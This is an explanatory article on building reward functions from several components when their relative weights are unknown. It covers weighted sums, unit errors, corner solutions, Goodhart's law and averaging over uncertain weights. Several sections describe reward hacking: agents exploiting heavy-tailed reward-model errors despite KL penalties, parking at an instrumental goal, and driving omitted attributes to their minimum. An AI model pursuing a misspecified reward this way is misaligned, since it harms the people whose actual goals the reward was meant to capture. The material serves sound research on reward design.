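# Combining Reward Components When Their Relative Weights Are Unknown

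## What does it mean for the weights of reward components to be unknown?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Engineers use the method for robots and game-playing programs, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models. A trained agent tends towards whatever the reward measures, so what it learns to do depends heavily on how the designer builds the reward function.

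The designer usually builds the reward function from parts. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress towards the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Each is a component, a quantity scored separately. Standard training methods maximise a single number, so the designer also needs a combination rule, a function that turns the component scores into one number.

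The most common rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each component r by a fixed weight w and adds the results:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Developers who train language models on several rewards at once usually add up all the components, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *GDPO*. A typical example is the agent reward in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, which adds five terms: correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and the validity of the agent's actions. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning keep the components separate for longer. They treat the reward as a list of numbers (a vector) and call the rule that combines them a utility function. A weighted sum is simple to implement because it turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a single reward, but it may fail to capture the behaviour people wanted, according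 to Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. The field therefore often uses non-linear rules.

Designers who combine reward components in a weighted sum seldom have a principled way to choose the weights. Knox and colleagues corresponded with researchers who had published driving systems, and researchers from eight papers described how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams had started with a linear reward and then adjusted the weights or the components by hand until the trained car drove acceptably. Weights found this way reflect what worked with one learning algorithm and one training length, so they are poor evidence of how much a collision matters compared with a late arrival.

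### Why designers lack the weights

Part of the difficulty is that reward components use different scales. In the tool-calling task that Liu and colleagues use, a format check gives 0 or 1, while a correctness score runs from −3 to 3. *SAW* (2026) uses the same two rewards and, in another task, a judge model's scores from 0 to 10 for quality and conciseness. Nobody chose these ranges to express priorities, but if a developer adds format and correctness with equal weights, moving from the lowest to the highest correctness score changes the total six times as much as passing the format check.

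GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method for language models, does not remove the imbalance. It scores each answer by subtracting the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the developer adds the components before this step, the division rescales them all by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that components with high variance can then dominate, whatever weights the developer intended. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls reward weights an unreliable interface for controlling trade-offs, since rewards differ in distribution and calibration as well as in scale.

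Components that come from a learned reward model raise a harder problem. Such a model is a neural network trained on human judgements to score answers. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, one can add the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, and a different amount for each prompt, and fit the data equally well (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*). A score of zero therefore has no meaning of its own.

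The lack of a fixed zero point doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks answers, but it can change the ranking under other rules. Suppose one answer scores 4 on both components and another scores 1 and 8. With equal weights, the sum favours the second answer by 9 to 8, and still favours it by 19 to 18 after we add 10 to every answer's first component. The product favours the first answer by 16 to 8, but after the same shift it favours the second by 88 to 56. Any rule that multiplies the scores or transforms them nonlinearly therefore needs a deliberately chosen zero point.

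The size of a learned score is hardly more meaningful. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested several reward models and measured, for each occupation, the gap between a model's scores for the female and male versions of otherwise identical sentences. The average gap was 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another. They attribute the difference to the models' arbitrary scales and do not interpret it as a difference in bias. A designer who added these two models' scores without rescaling them would in effect be using only the first.

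Better preference data can settle the scale of a reward only with an assumption about how people make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that error-free comparisons cannot distinguish a reward from any positive multiple of it, however many comparisons one collects. Noisy comparisons can reveal more, because people err more often when two options lie close together, but the analyst must know the form of the noise. In the standard formula, a noise parameter β multiplies the reward, so a reward ten times larger with a β ten times smaller predicts identical data. Even when β is known, the resulting unit measures how much annotators agree, not how much a component matters. Annotators may be nearly unanimous about which answer has the tidier layout and split over which gives the wiser advice, in which case the layout scores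 will lie further apart even if the advice matters more.

That leaves asking people directly. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another, and identifies twelve mistakes people often make when setting them. One well-documented error is to weight objectives without considering the range of outcomes on each. "Safety matters twice as much as speed" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much safety and how much speed. If two jobs differ in pay by a few dollars, pay should hardly affect the choice, however important money is. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on this principle. When people stated importance weights directly, the weights did not change with the range of outcomes, though the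 theory requires them to.

Weights chosen without checking the tradeoffs they imply can be far off, as reward functions for driving show. Suppose a reward function gives 100 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash. Driving then scores better on average than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. The designer has made one crash cancel out nine completed trips, perhaps without noticing. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking place. Even the strictest of the nine would favor driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. The others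 were meant for roads, and it is hard to believe that their designers would have defended these tradeoffs if they had seen the figures.

Some philosophers doubt that a correct weight always exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if they lack a common unit of measurement, and incomparable if no positive value relation, such as "better than", holds between them. Things without a common unit can still be comparable, because one can judge correctly that one option is better without being able to measure how much better. A designer may therefore be sure that a crash is worse than a late arrival but have no number for their relative weight.

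### Unit factor and exchange rate

"We don't know the weights" can mean two quite different things, and a small example keeps them apart. An agent has 10 units of effort. It spends x of them on component A and y on component B, with x + y = 10 and neither below zero. The reward function records A as x and B as m times y. The multiplier m is the unit factor, and it comes only from the choice of units: if the log has A in hours and B in minutes, m is 60. Separately, a unit of B is truly worth k units of A. This k is the exchange rate, and the true value of a split is

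x + k·y

The example takes k to be the same over the whole range, which real trade-offs often are not.

When k = 2 and m = 60, an agent that spends 4 units on A and 6 on B produces a true value of 4 + 12 = 16, while the log shows 4 and 360. A weighted sum with weight w on the recorded B gives x + w·m·y, which matches the true value when w = k/m, or 1/30. If the designer knows that B is worth twice as much as A but sets w = 2, overlooking that B is recorded in minutes, the agent trains on x + 120y. It then behaves as if the designer had believed B was worth 120 times as much as A. Only the product of w and m affects the reward, so people easily confuse not knowing what B is worth with not knowing its units.

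They need different remedies. A designer can find m by reading the code or looking at the spread of recorded scores, without making a value judgment. Logs don't contain k, because it depends on what people care about. Knox and colleagues stress that in driving, passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians will not all agree.

Many technical fixes correct for m but leave k unchanged. GDPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, normalises each component within its group of answers before adding the components together. Multiplying a component by 60 multiplies both each answer's deviation from the mean and the standard deviation by 60, so the unit factor cancels. One standard deviation of A then counts as much as one standard deviation of B, which is also an exchange rate, though nobody chose it. This rate can also change as the model improves. If half of a group of 16 answers fail a pass-or-fail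 check, a pass and a fail are about two standard deviations apart. If the model gets better and only one answer fails, they are about four apart, so failing the check counts twice as much relative to a component whose spread stayed the same.

Another response is to postpone the choice of weights. For cases where the utility function is unknown, Vamplew and colleagues describe training a set of agents, each optimal for a different setting of the function, and letting people pick one at run time. Liang and colleagues train a separate policy (a way of choosing outputs) for each reward and mix the policies when the model is in use, so that a user can change the balance without retraining. Both approaches make a wrong choice easier to correct, but somebody still has to choose.

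"Scale" also has a meaning in AI safety that is unrelated to m or k. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asks whether a safety proposal keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, as an AI's capabilities change. One property he discusses is robustness to relative scale, which means that the system does not depend on its subsystems being similarly powerful. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, strengthening only the suggester may produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Conjecture, an AI safety company, later described the same idea in terms of symmetrical capabilities between subsystems. This kind of scale does not involve numerical weights, and multiplying the checker's score by ten would not make it better at finding flaws. In an essay on multi-objective reinforcement learning, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert call the numerical problem the objective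 calibration problem, which is how to put competing values on suitable relative numerical scales so that one does not dominate the others.

### The candidate rules and two tests

If both m and k are uncertain, a designer can keep the weighted sum and try to estimate the weights better, or replace it with another rule. The main options work as follows in the 10-unit example.

| Rule | Number to maximise | How it treats the components |
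|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | x + w·m·y | Each unit of a component adds the same amount, however much there already is |
| Concave rule | for example √x + √(m·y) | Each further unit adds less than the one before |
| Max-min | the smaller of x and m·y | Only the worst component counts |
| Product | x · (m·y) | A component near zero drags the whole score towards zero |
| Satisficing | x up to a target, plus m·y up to a target | Credit stops once a component reaches a sufficient level |

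The log-sum, which adds the logarithms of the components, ranks options the same way the product does. Max-min and the product are both conjunctive rules, which means they give a high reward only when all the components are high.

One test of each rule is how much a scaling error changes behaviour. We can measure this by holding k fixed, changing m, and counting how many of the ten units of effort shift from one component to the other. A small shift is good if the change in m was a mistake about units. But a rule that ignores m may also ignore k, and then a designer who knows the exchange rate can't use it to influence behaviour.

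The other test is whether the agent can drive a component to an extreme, putting all the effort into A and none into B, or the reverse. This test is motivated by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people or machines optimise for the measure. For example, a reward with wrong weights may rank ordinary behaviour sensibly and still give its highest score to something its designer would reject. An agent can pass one test and fail the other. If it put all ten units into A whatever the value of m, it would be completely insensitive to scaling errors, but B would get nothing.

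## Why does maximising a weighted sum push one component to an extreme?

An agent that maximises a weighted sum in the 10-unit example puts all its effort into a single component. Write c for the product w·m, the number by which the reward multiplies B. Since y = 10 − x, the reward is

x + c(10 − x) = 10c + (1 − c)x

When c is below 1, each unit of effort moved from B to A raises the reward by the same amount, 1 − c, so the agent does best by putting all its effort into A. When c is above 1, it does best by putting all its effort into B. An optimum like this, with all the effort in one component, is called a corner solution. When c is exactly 1, every split earns 10, so the reward doesn't favour any of them.

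A very small change in the weight can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour. With c = 0.99, putting all ten units of effort into A earns 10, an even split earns 9.95 and putting everything into B earns 9.9. With c = 1.01, the same choices earn 10, 10.05 and 10.1, so the agent moves all its effort from A to B. A change in c that doesn't cross 1 has no effect, however large it is. The designer who trained on x + 120y instead of x + 2y would have got the same behaviour from either, because both put everything into B. A designer who thought B was worth half as much as A, and made the same mistake about minutes, would train on x + 30y instead of x + 0.5y. The agent would then put everything into B instead of A, and the true value would fall from 10 to 5.

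If a unit of B is worth k units of A at every level, one of the two corners is the best outcome, and maximising the sum picks the wrong one only when c and k lie on opposite sides of 1. But people often value the first units of something more than later ones. If the true value is √x + √y, for example, an even split is worth 4.47 and either corner only 3.16, yet no value of c makes the agent prefer the even split to both corners.

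The result also depends on the shape of the trade-off. In the example, gaining a unit of A always means giving up one unit of B. Suppose instead that each further unit of A means giving up more B than the last, so that the best available outcomes satisfy x² + y² = 100. A weighted sum with c = 1 then leads to 7.07 units of each, and c = 1.01 only shifts this to 7.04 of A and 7.11 of B. Diminishing returns of this kind can keep a weighted sum away from the extremes, but a large enough error in the weights still pushes it close to one. If the designer forgets a factor of 60, the agent ends up with 0.17 units of A and almost 10 of B.

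### Corners in the space of policies

The same geometry applies to the whole sequence of choices a trained agent makes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by a list with one entry for every pair of a state and an action. Each entry records how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that pair and adding the results gives the policy's expected total reward, which is therefore a linear function of the list, whatever the rewards are.

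When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the achievable lists form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same state. A linear function on this polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points along an edge or face may tie. If a designer changes the weights slightly, the best policy usually stays the same, but once the change passes a critical angle, the best policy switches to another corner.

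A corner of this solid can still balance the components. Suppose an agent has three fixed routines, which yield 10 and 0, 7 and 7, or 0 and 10 units of A and B. The balanced routine maximises the weighted sum for every c between 3/7 and 7/3. Maximising a weighted sum therefore yields none of a component only if the environment has no good routine in between, or if the weights are far enough off to skip it. The same argument holds if a designer applies a square root or a product to the components at every step, because the result is still one reward per state and action, and some corner is still optimal. Only a rule applied to totals or averages over many steps changes this.

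Karwowski and colleagues used the same picture to explain why a slightly wrong reward can help at first and do harm later. Training usually starts inside the solid. If the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it. The proxy still rises, but the true reward may now fall, and the same can happen at each new face.

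"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measures how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly. The experiments used small simulated environments, such as grids, random transition tables and branching trees, with pairs of random reward functions. One function in each pair was the true reward, and the proxies were weighted sums of the two in varying proportions, so each proxy put some weight on an irrelevant term. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Random rewards are a poor model of what a careful designer writes, so this figure doesn't predict how often real projects fail, but it does show that the effect can occur in simple environments.

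They also derived a stopping rule. If the designer knows an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, training can stop before any true reward within that angle starts to fall. The rule prevented this decline every time in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A designer who doesn't know the weights will also struggle to bound the angle, and the guarantee no longer holds if the bound is wrong.

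### Compromises that no weights can select

Sometimes no choice of weights makes a weighted sum select a good compromise. Suppose that switching between tasks uses up two units of the agent's effort, so it can produce 10 units of A, 10 of B, or 4 of each. None of these options beats another on both components, so all three lie on the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes in which no component can rise without another falling. With a weight of 1 on A and c on B, the weighted sums are 10, 10c and 4 + 4c. The compromise matches the first option only if c is at least 1.5, and the second only if c is at most two thirds, so no value of c selects it. Maximising either the smaller component (4 against 0) or the product (16 against 0) would select the compromise.

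On a graph with one component on each axis, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means pushing this line outward until it touches the last achievable outcome. Where the boundary of achievable outcomes bulges outward, some choice of weights reaches each point. No choice reaches a point inside a dent, because the line can move further out and still touch the boundary on either side. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) makes a geometrical argument of this kind against the common engineering practice of mapping the whole boundary by solving the problem repeatedly with different weights, which reaches every part of the boundary only if there are no dents.

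*Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches* (2024) restates a known theorem that in a convex problem, which has no dents, every Pareto-optimal point solves the weighted-sum problem for some set of weights. But other points may solve it for the same weights. In the 10-unit example, every split solves the problem at c = 1, so the designer can't use the weight to select 6 units of A and 4 of B.

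Choosing at random fills the dents, but only on average. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between 10 units of A and 10 units of B averages 5 of each, which is better than 4 of each. The solid that Karwowski and colleagues describe has no dents because it includes randomised policies, each represented by its average results. Each run still yields 10 of one component and none of the other. If A is a medical answer's accuracy and B is its clarity, half the patients get an accurate answer they can't follow and the other half get a clear one that is wrong.

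### What happens to components left out of the reward

A designer who doesn't know how to weight a component may leave it out, which gives it a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed the effects of such omissions in a general model. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The machine's objective includes only some of them. Raising any attribute uses up some of a shared budget, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The machine improves its objective step by step until no further improvement is possible.

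If this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase its score, so the process could not yet have settled.

The theorem assumes only that the objective is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes, not that it is a weighted sum. A concave rule over the included components satisfies the same conditions, so switching to one doesn't protect a component that was left out. The weighted sum is special because it can also push a component to its minimum when that component is in the reward. In the 10-unit example, B drops to zero at c = 0.99, just as it does at c = 0.

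The minimum to which optimisation drives the omitted attributes might be tolerable. A further theorem gives the condition under which optimisation eventually pushes the person's overall utility below any given level. Roughly, going too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Along with some technical conditions, it is sufficient that the value gained per unit of resource keeps shrinking towards zero as an attribute grows. This diminishing value is also why a balance between attributes is desirable.

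Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a true utility of 20. If the objective adds up only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends up with 7.07 of each and zero of the other two, for a true utility of 14.14. In their simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, true utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level. The same happened for every choice of two attributes.

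They proposed two remedies within the model. The machine can hold fixed the attributes omitted from its objective, which is hard when nobody has listed them, or people can revise the objective as the situation changes. Combining the two leads to the best state if each revision targets the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resource. People then need to know those values at the current point, which is easier than knowing the correct weights for every situation but still takes some idea of the exchange rate between attributes.

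The model assumes that everything competes for the same resources and that the machine optimises fully. If improving one component also improves another, leaving the second out of the reward does little harm. Later theory has shown that severe harm can also occur when nothing is left out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward that is correct everywhere except at an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards something else. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If that wait is 1,000 steps, for example, the final goal gives only about M/1,000 per step. If the mistaken reward gives M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, the agent does best by staying there permanently. The error is small relative to M, but it determines the agent's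 behaviour because the agent can collect it repeatedly. Developers have since encountered failures of summed rewards in training language models too.

### When one term has a heavy tail

The weighted sum has another weakness, even without competition for resources. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. The effect on V of selecting for very high U depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

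Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and X exceeds any large value t with probability 1/t³. The chance that V alone reaches 10 is about 8 in 10²⁴, while the chance that X alone does is 1 in 1,000. A total of 10 or more is therefore almost certainly due to the error, X. More generally, Kwa and colleagues proved that if the two terms are independent and the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than that of V, then the average of V among outcomes selected for a high sum approaches its average without selection as the threshold rises.

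The theorem applies whether or not X is a mistake. If X and V are both legitimate components, but X has a heavy tail and V a light one, selecting for a high total eventually stops favouring high values of V. A smaller positive weight on X delays this but can't prevent it, because multiplying a heavy-tailed quantity by a positive constant leaves its tail heavy. Better estimates of the weights therefore don't solve the problem under these conditions.

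Penalising KL divergence, a common safeguard in training language models, doesn't solve the problem either. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues showed that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with very little KL divergence. In the example above, a model could produce an answer with an error above one million once in every 100,000 answers. This alone would add at least 10 to its average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003.

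If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, V grows without limit as the penalty weakens, which is reassuring. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random and generated texts and searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found nothing extreme. But both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

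The weaker part of this reassurance is the assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of true quality. If the model makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on excellent ones, the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall under heavy optimisation. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can do harm where extreme values are real. In their example, a trading agent with a capped reward would treat a large loss and a ruinous one as equally bad.

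### Why weights hardly matter for prediction

This seems to contradict a long line of work in statistics and psychology, which found that people who add up several indicators can choose almost any weights and do about equally well. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) recounts Samuel Wilks's 1938 proof that, with enough positively correlated indicators, virtually any weighted sum gives the same predictions.

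Wainer's theorem about equal weights covers k uncorrelated predictors, all rescaled to the same spread, whose correct weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer puts the expected loss from replacing every weight with 0.5 at less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome. The proof omits a division by the width of the range. The corrected figure is k/48, or about 2% of the variance per predictor, so using equal weights when the correct ones are unknown still loses little.

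*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports the same pattern in real data. In one study, the task was to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Human judges' predictions correlated 0.33 with the grades on average. Sums with random weights of the right sign reached 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. Weights fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest reached 0.57, slightly below equal weights. Dawes describes the optimum as flat because weights near the best ones produce nearly the same output.

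Two conditions limit what this means for reward design. Dawes standardised every variable first and calls equal weighting without that step nonsensical, so the finding offers no protection against a wrong unit factor. And Dawes says that the result generally holds as long as the indicators don't correlate negatively with one another. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let A and B each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and compare a designer who maximises A + B with one who maximises A + 3B. The correlation between the two sums is

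2√((1 + ρ)/(5 + 3ρ))

| Correlation between A and B | Correlation between A + B and A + 3B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

Tripling a weight hardly changes which options rank highest when A and B tend to rise together. But when one tends to rise as the other falls, A + B is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on the weights.

Optimisation moves a system from the top of this table towards the bottom. At the start of training, an agent does many things badly, and fixing one of them often improves several components at once. For example, a model that learns to read the question gives answers that are both more accurate and more concise. These shared improvements run out by the time the agent reaches the Pareto boundary. With two components, any further gain in one then means a loss in the other.

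Selection alone has the same effect. Suppose a developer samples many answers whose scores, A and B, follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and keeps the 1% with the highest A + B. Among the answers kept, the correlation between A and B is about −0.55, because an answer with a low A needs a high B to be selected. The correlation between A + B and A + 3B falls from 0.96 to 0.73. Training goes further, since it also produces new answers that the original model would hardly ever have given. In Dawes's studies, by contrast, the researchers' choice of weights did not change the students' files.

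One of Dawes's examples contains both situations. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, but the city could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each of the three criteria, then weighted the criteria equally. The top-scoring bullet beat the old one on all three, so any positive weights would have favoured it. But Dawes mentions in a footnote that eight bullets lay on the Pareto boundary between stopping power and harm. Among those eight, bullets with more stopping power also did more harm, so the choice depended on the weights the city could not agree on.

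## Does uncertainty about the weights justify anything other than a weighted sum?

If the true value is linear in the components, not knowing the weights is no reason to give up the weighted sum. Suppose that in the 10-unit example the designer thinks the exchange rate k is either 0.1 or 10, with equal chances. A split of x units of A and y units of B is then worth either x + 0.1y or x + 10y, and the average of the two is

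x + 5.05y

This is again a weighted sum, with the mean of k as the weight. The same holds for any number of components and any beliefs about their weights, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The amount of uncertainty makes no difference, since a designer who was sure that k is 5.05 would choose the same split. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that planning for the average over possible rewards is equivalent to planning with their mean.

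Maximising this average puts all ten units into B, which is worth 50.5 on average, against 30.25 for an even split and 10 for putting everything into A. This is a gamble, because ten units of B are worth 100 if k is 10 but only 1 if k is 0.1. Under expected-utility theory, the gamble is justified as long as the numbers reflect everything the designer cares about, including any dislike of risk. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) mention a related argument for the sum in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. They take Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to suggest that maximising a fixed linear combination of correctly specified utility functions leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome.

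### Accepting an extreme outcome in advance

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, defends even the extreme policies that averaging produces. In his example, a robot can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One candidate reward gives 1 for every turn in the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn in the right square. The robot assigns 50.1% probability to the first and 49.9% to the second, and it can't learn more about which is correct. Its best policy is still to go left and stay there forever.

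Armstrong considers someone who cares only about the right-hand reward and doesn't yet know which candidate will turn out to be more probable. If the two are equally likely to be, a robot that always pursues the more probable reward gives this person an even chance of getting 1,000 over 1,000 turns, or 500 on average. A robot that shuttles between the two squares spends half its turns in the square between them, so each reward gets only about 250. The person therefore accepts the extreme policy in advance and objects only after learning that the right-hand reward is less probable.

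The robot loses much less reward by sharing its time between the two sides if it changes sides only once. If it spends 500 turns on the left and then crosses over, it loses a single turn, and each reward totals about 500 for certain. Anyone with even a slight dislike of risk would prefer this. Armstrong's example therefore shows that an extreme policy can be acceptable, but it doesn't show that a balanced policy has to lose much reward.

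The defence also has conditions, and Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes because they sense that real cases violate those conditions. One condition is that the robot averages over all the candidate rewards instead of pursuing only the most probable one. The two approaches coincide in the example only because no square earns both rewards and both are equally easy to earn. If another square pays 0.7 under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one, staying there earns 0.600 per turn on average, against 0.501 in the left square. A robot that averages would choose the new square, but one that pursues only the more probable reward would still choose the left square.

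The probabilities must also not be biased against the correct reward. Learning methods tend to give simple hypotheses higher probability, and what people want is probably complicated, so the correct reward may get a low probability or be missing from the list. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to meet. A reward that is easy to earn causes a different problem, because it attracts effort that should have gone to a more demanding reward. He proposes rescaling the candidates before averaging them, but adds that every standard way of doing this introduces some distortion.

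The last condition concerns diminishing returns. Suppose that after n turns in a square, the next turn there gives a reward of only 1/(log n + 1), which is about 0.13 after 1,000 turns. The best policy then keeps returning to both squares, whatever their probabilities, as long as neither is zero. Armstrong argues that people's values also have diminishing returns, so that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. A designer who accepts this can still average over the unknown weights, but the terms in the sum are now concave, so the result is a concave rule instead of a plain weighted sum of the components. One reader objected that nobody knows how fast the returns diminish, and that candidates whose returns diminish slowly would dominate the average. Armstrong replied that those candidates need rescaling too.

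An anonymous commenter on Armstrong's post proposed judging conflicts between rewards by the shape of the Pareto boundary. If the boundary bulges outward, only strong beliefs lead to an extreme policy. If it is flat or bends inward, moderate beliefs are enough, and rescaling a reward only moves the tipping point between one extreme and the other. Armstrong had originally written that conflicts matter more when the rewards are "negative sum", but the commenter showed that this was the wrong test. In Armstrong's example of a harmful conflict, the chosen square scored 1.5 under one reward and −0.1 under the other, a higher total than the 0.7 and 0.5 in the harmless example. Armstrong agreed and revised the post.

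Armstrong at first doubted that rescaling belonged in this picture, because it is meant to stop a 1% chance of a reward 100 times as large from counting the same as an ordinary-sized reward that is certain. The reader answered that one can put every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat any other scale as a change in the probabilities, and Armstrong accepted this. Only the product of a reward's probability and its scale affects the policy, just as only the product of w and m did earlier. A scaling error therefore has the same effect as a mistaken belief about which reward is correct.

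Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example in which the boundary bulges. An assistant must book one of four flights for its owner, Alice, who has said she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. One candidate reward subtracts 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. If both are equally likely, the average reward subtracts 5 per dollar and 5 per hour. The $2 flight then scores highest at −35, compared with −40 for the $6 flight and −50 for each of the other two. As with the curved trade-off earlier, the plain weighted sum picks a compromise, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that the assistant ask Alice before booking.

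Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on Armstrong's post that the averaging argument assumes the agent can't learn anything more, so it leaves out the value of asking. If the designer in the opening example could find out k before the agent commits its effort, the agent would produce 10 units of A when k is 0.1 and 10 units of B when k is 10. This would be worth 55 on average instead of 50.5.

Abram Demski had raised a more basic objection earlier in 2019, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. A mixture of slightly wrong objectives is just another slightly wrong objective, so it isn't clear why it would be safe to optimise hard. The probability of the correct objective sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, but doesn't reserve any resources for it. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the correct one has a probability of 0.4. An outcome that scores 0 on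 the correct objective and 1 on all the others averages 0.6, and beats an outcome that scores 1 on the correct objective and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.4. In the worst case, the correct objective needs a probability above one half to have any influence on the choice.

Armstrong replied that this holds only if the correct objective is roughly linear in resources. If losing one key ingredient is a disaster, the average falls steeply before the ingredient disappears, and the agent has a reason to stop. Demski accepted that some assumption of this kind is necessary. He hoped to find one in how the candidate objectives arise, since objectives learned from the same data should have a lot in common.

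### The average depends on the unit of account

The figure of 5.05 depends on measuring everything in units of A. In units of B, a unit of A is worth 1/k, which is 10 or 0.1 with equal chances and so also averages 5.05. The average value of a split is then 5.05x + y, so all ten units go to A instead of B, even though the beliefs about k haven't changed.

The reversal comes from dividing by k, not from the unit factor m. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies the value by 60 whatever k is, so it can't change which split has the highest average. Measuring value in units of B instead of A divides it by k, which is 0.1 in one case and 10 in the other. The case in which k is 0.1 then counts for 100 times as much as before, relative to the other, which has the same effect as keeping units of A and raising the probability of k = 0.1 from 50% to about 99%. If the trade-off curves outward, the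 reversal is less extreme but still happens. For example, if the best outcomes satisfy x² + y² = 100, averaging in units of A leads to 1.9 units of A and 9.8 of B, and averaging in units of B leads to the reverse.

Brian Tomasik analyses this reversal in *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He asks whether to spare one human or two elephants from pain, given a 50% chance that all three count equally and a 50% chance that an elephant counts a quarter as much as a human. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 0.5, an average of 1.25, which favours the elephants. If helping the two elephants is worth 1, helping the human is worth 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25 but favours the human. The name comes from a puzzle in which one of two envelopes holds twice as much money as the other, and a careless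 calculation makes the envelope you don't hold seem worth 1.25 times as much as yours. Tomasik credits a writer called DanielLC with noticing in 2009 that the argument can run in both directions, and Carl Shulman with the comparison to the envelopes.

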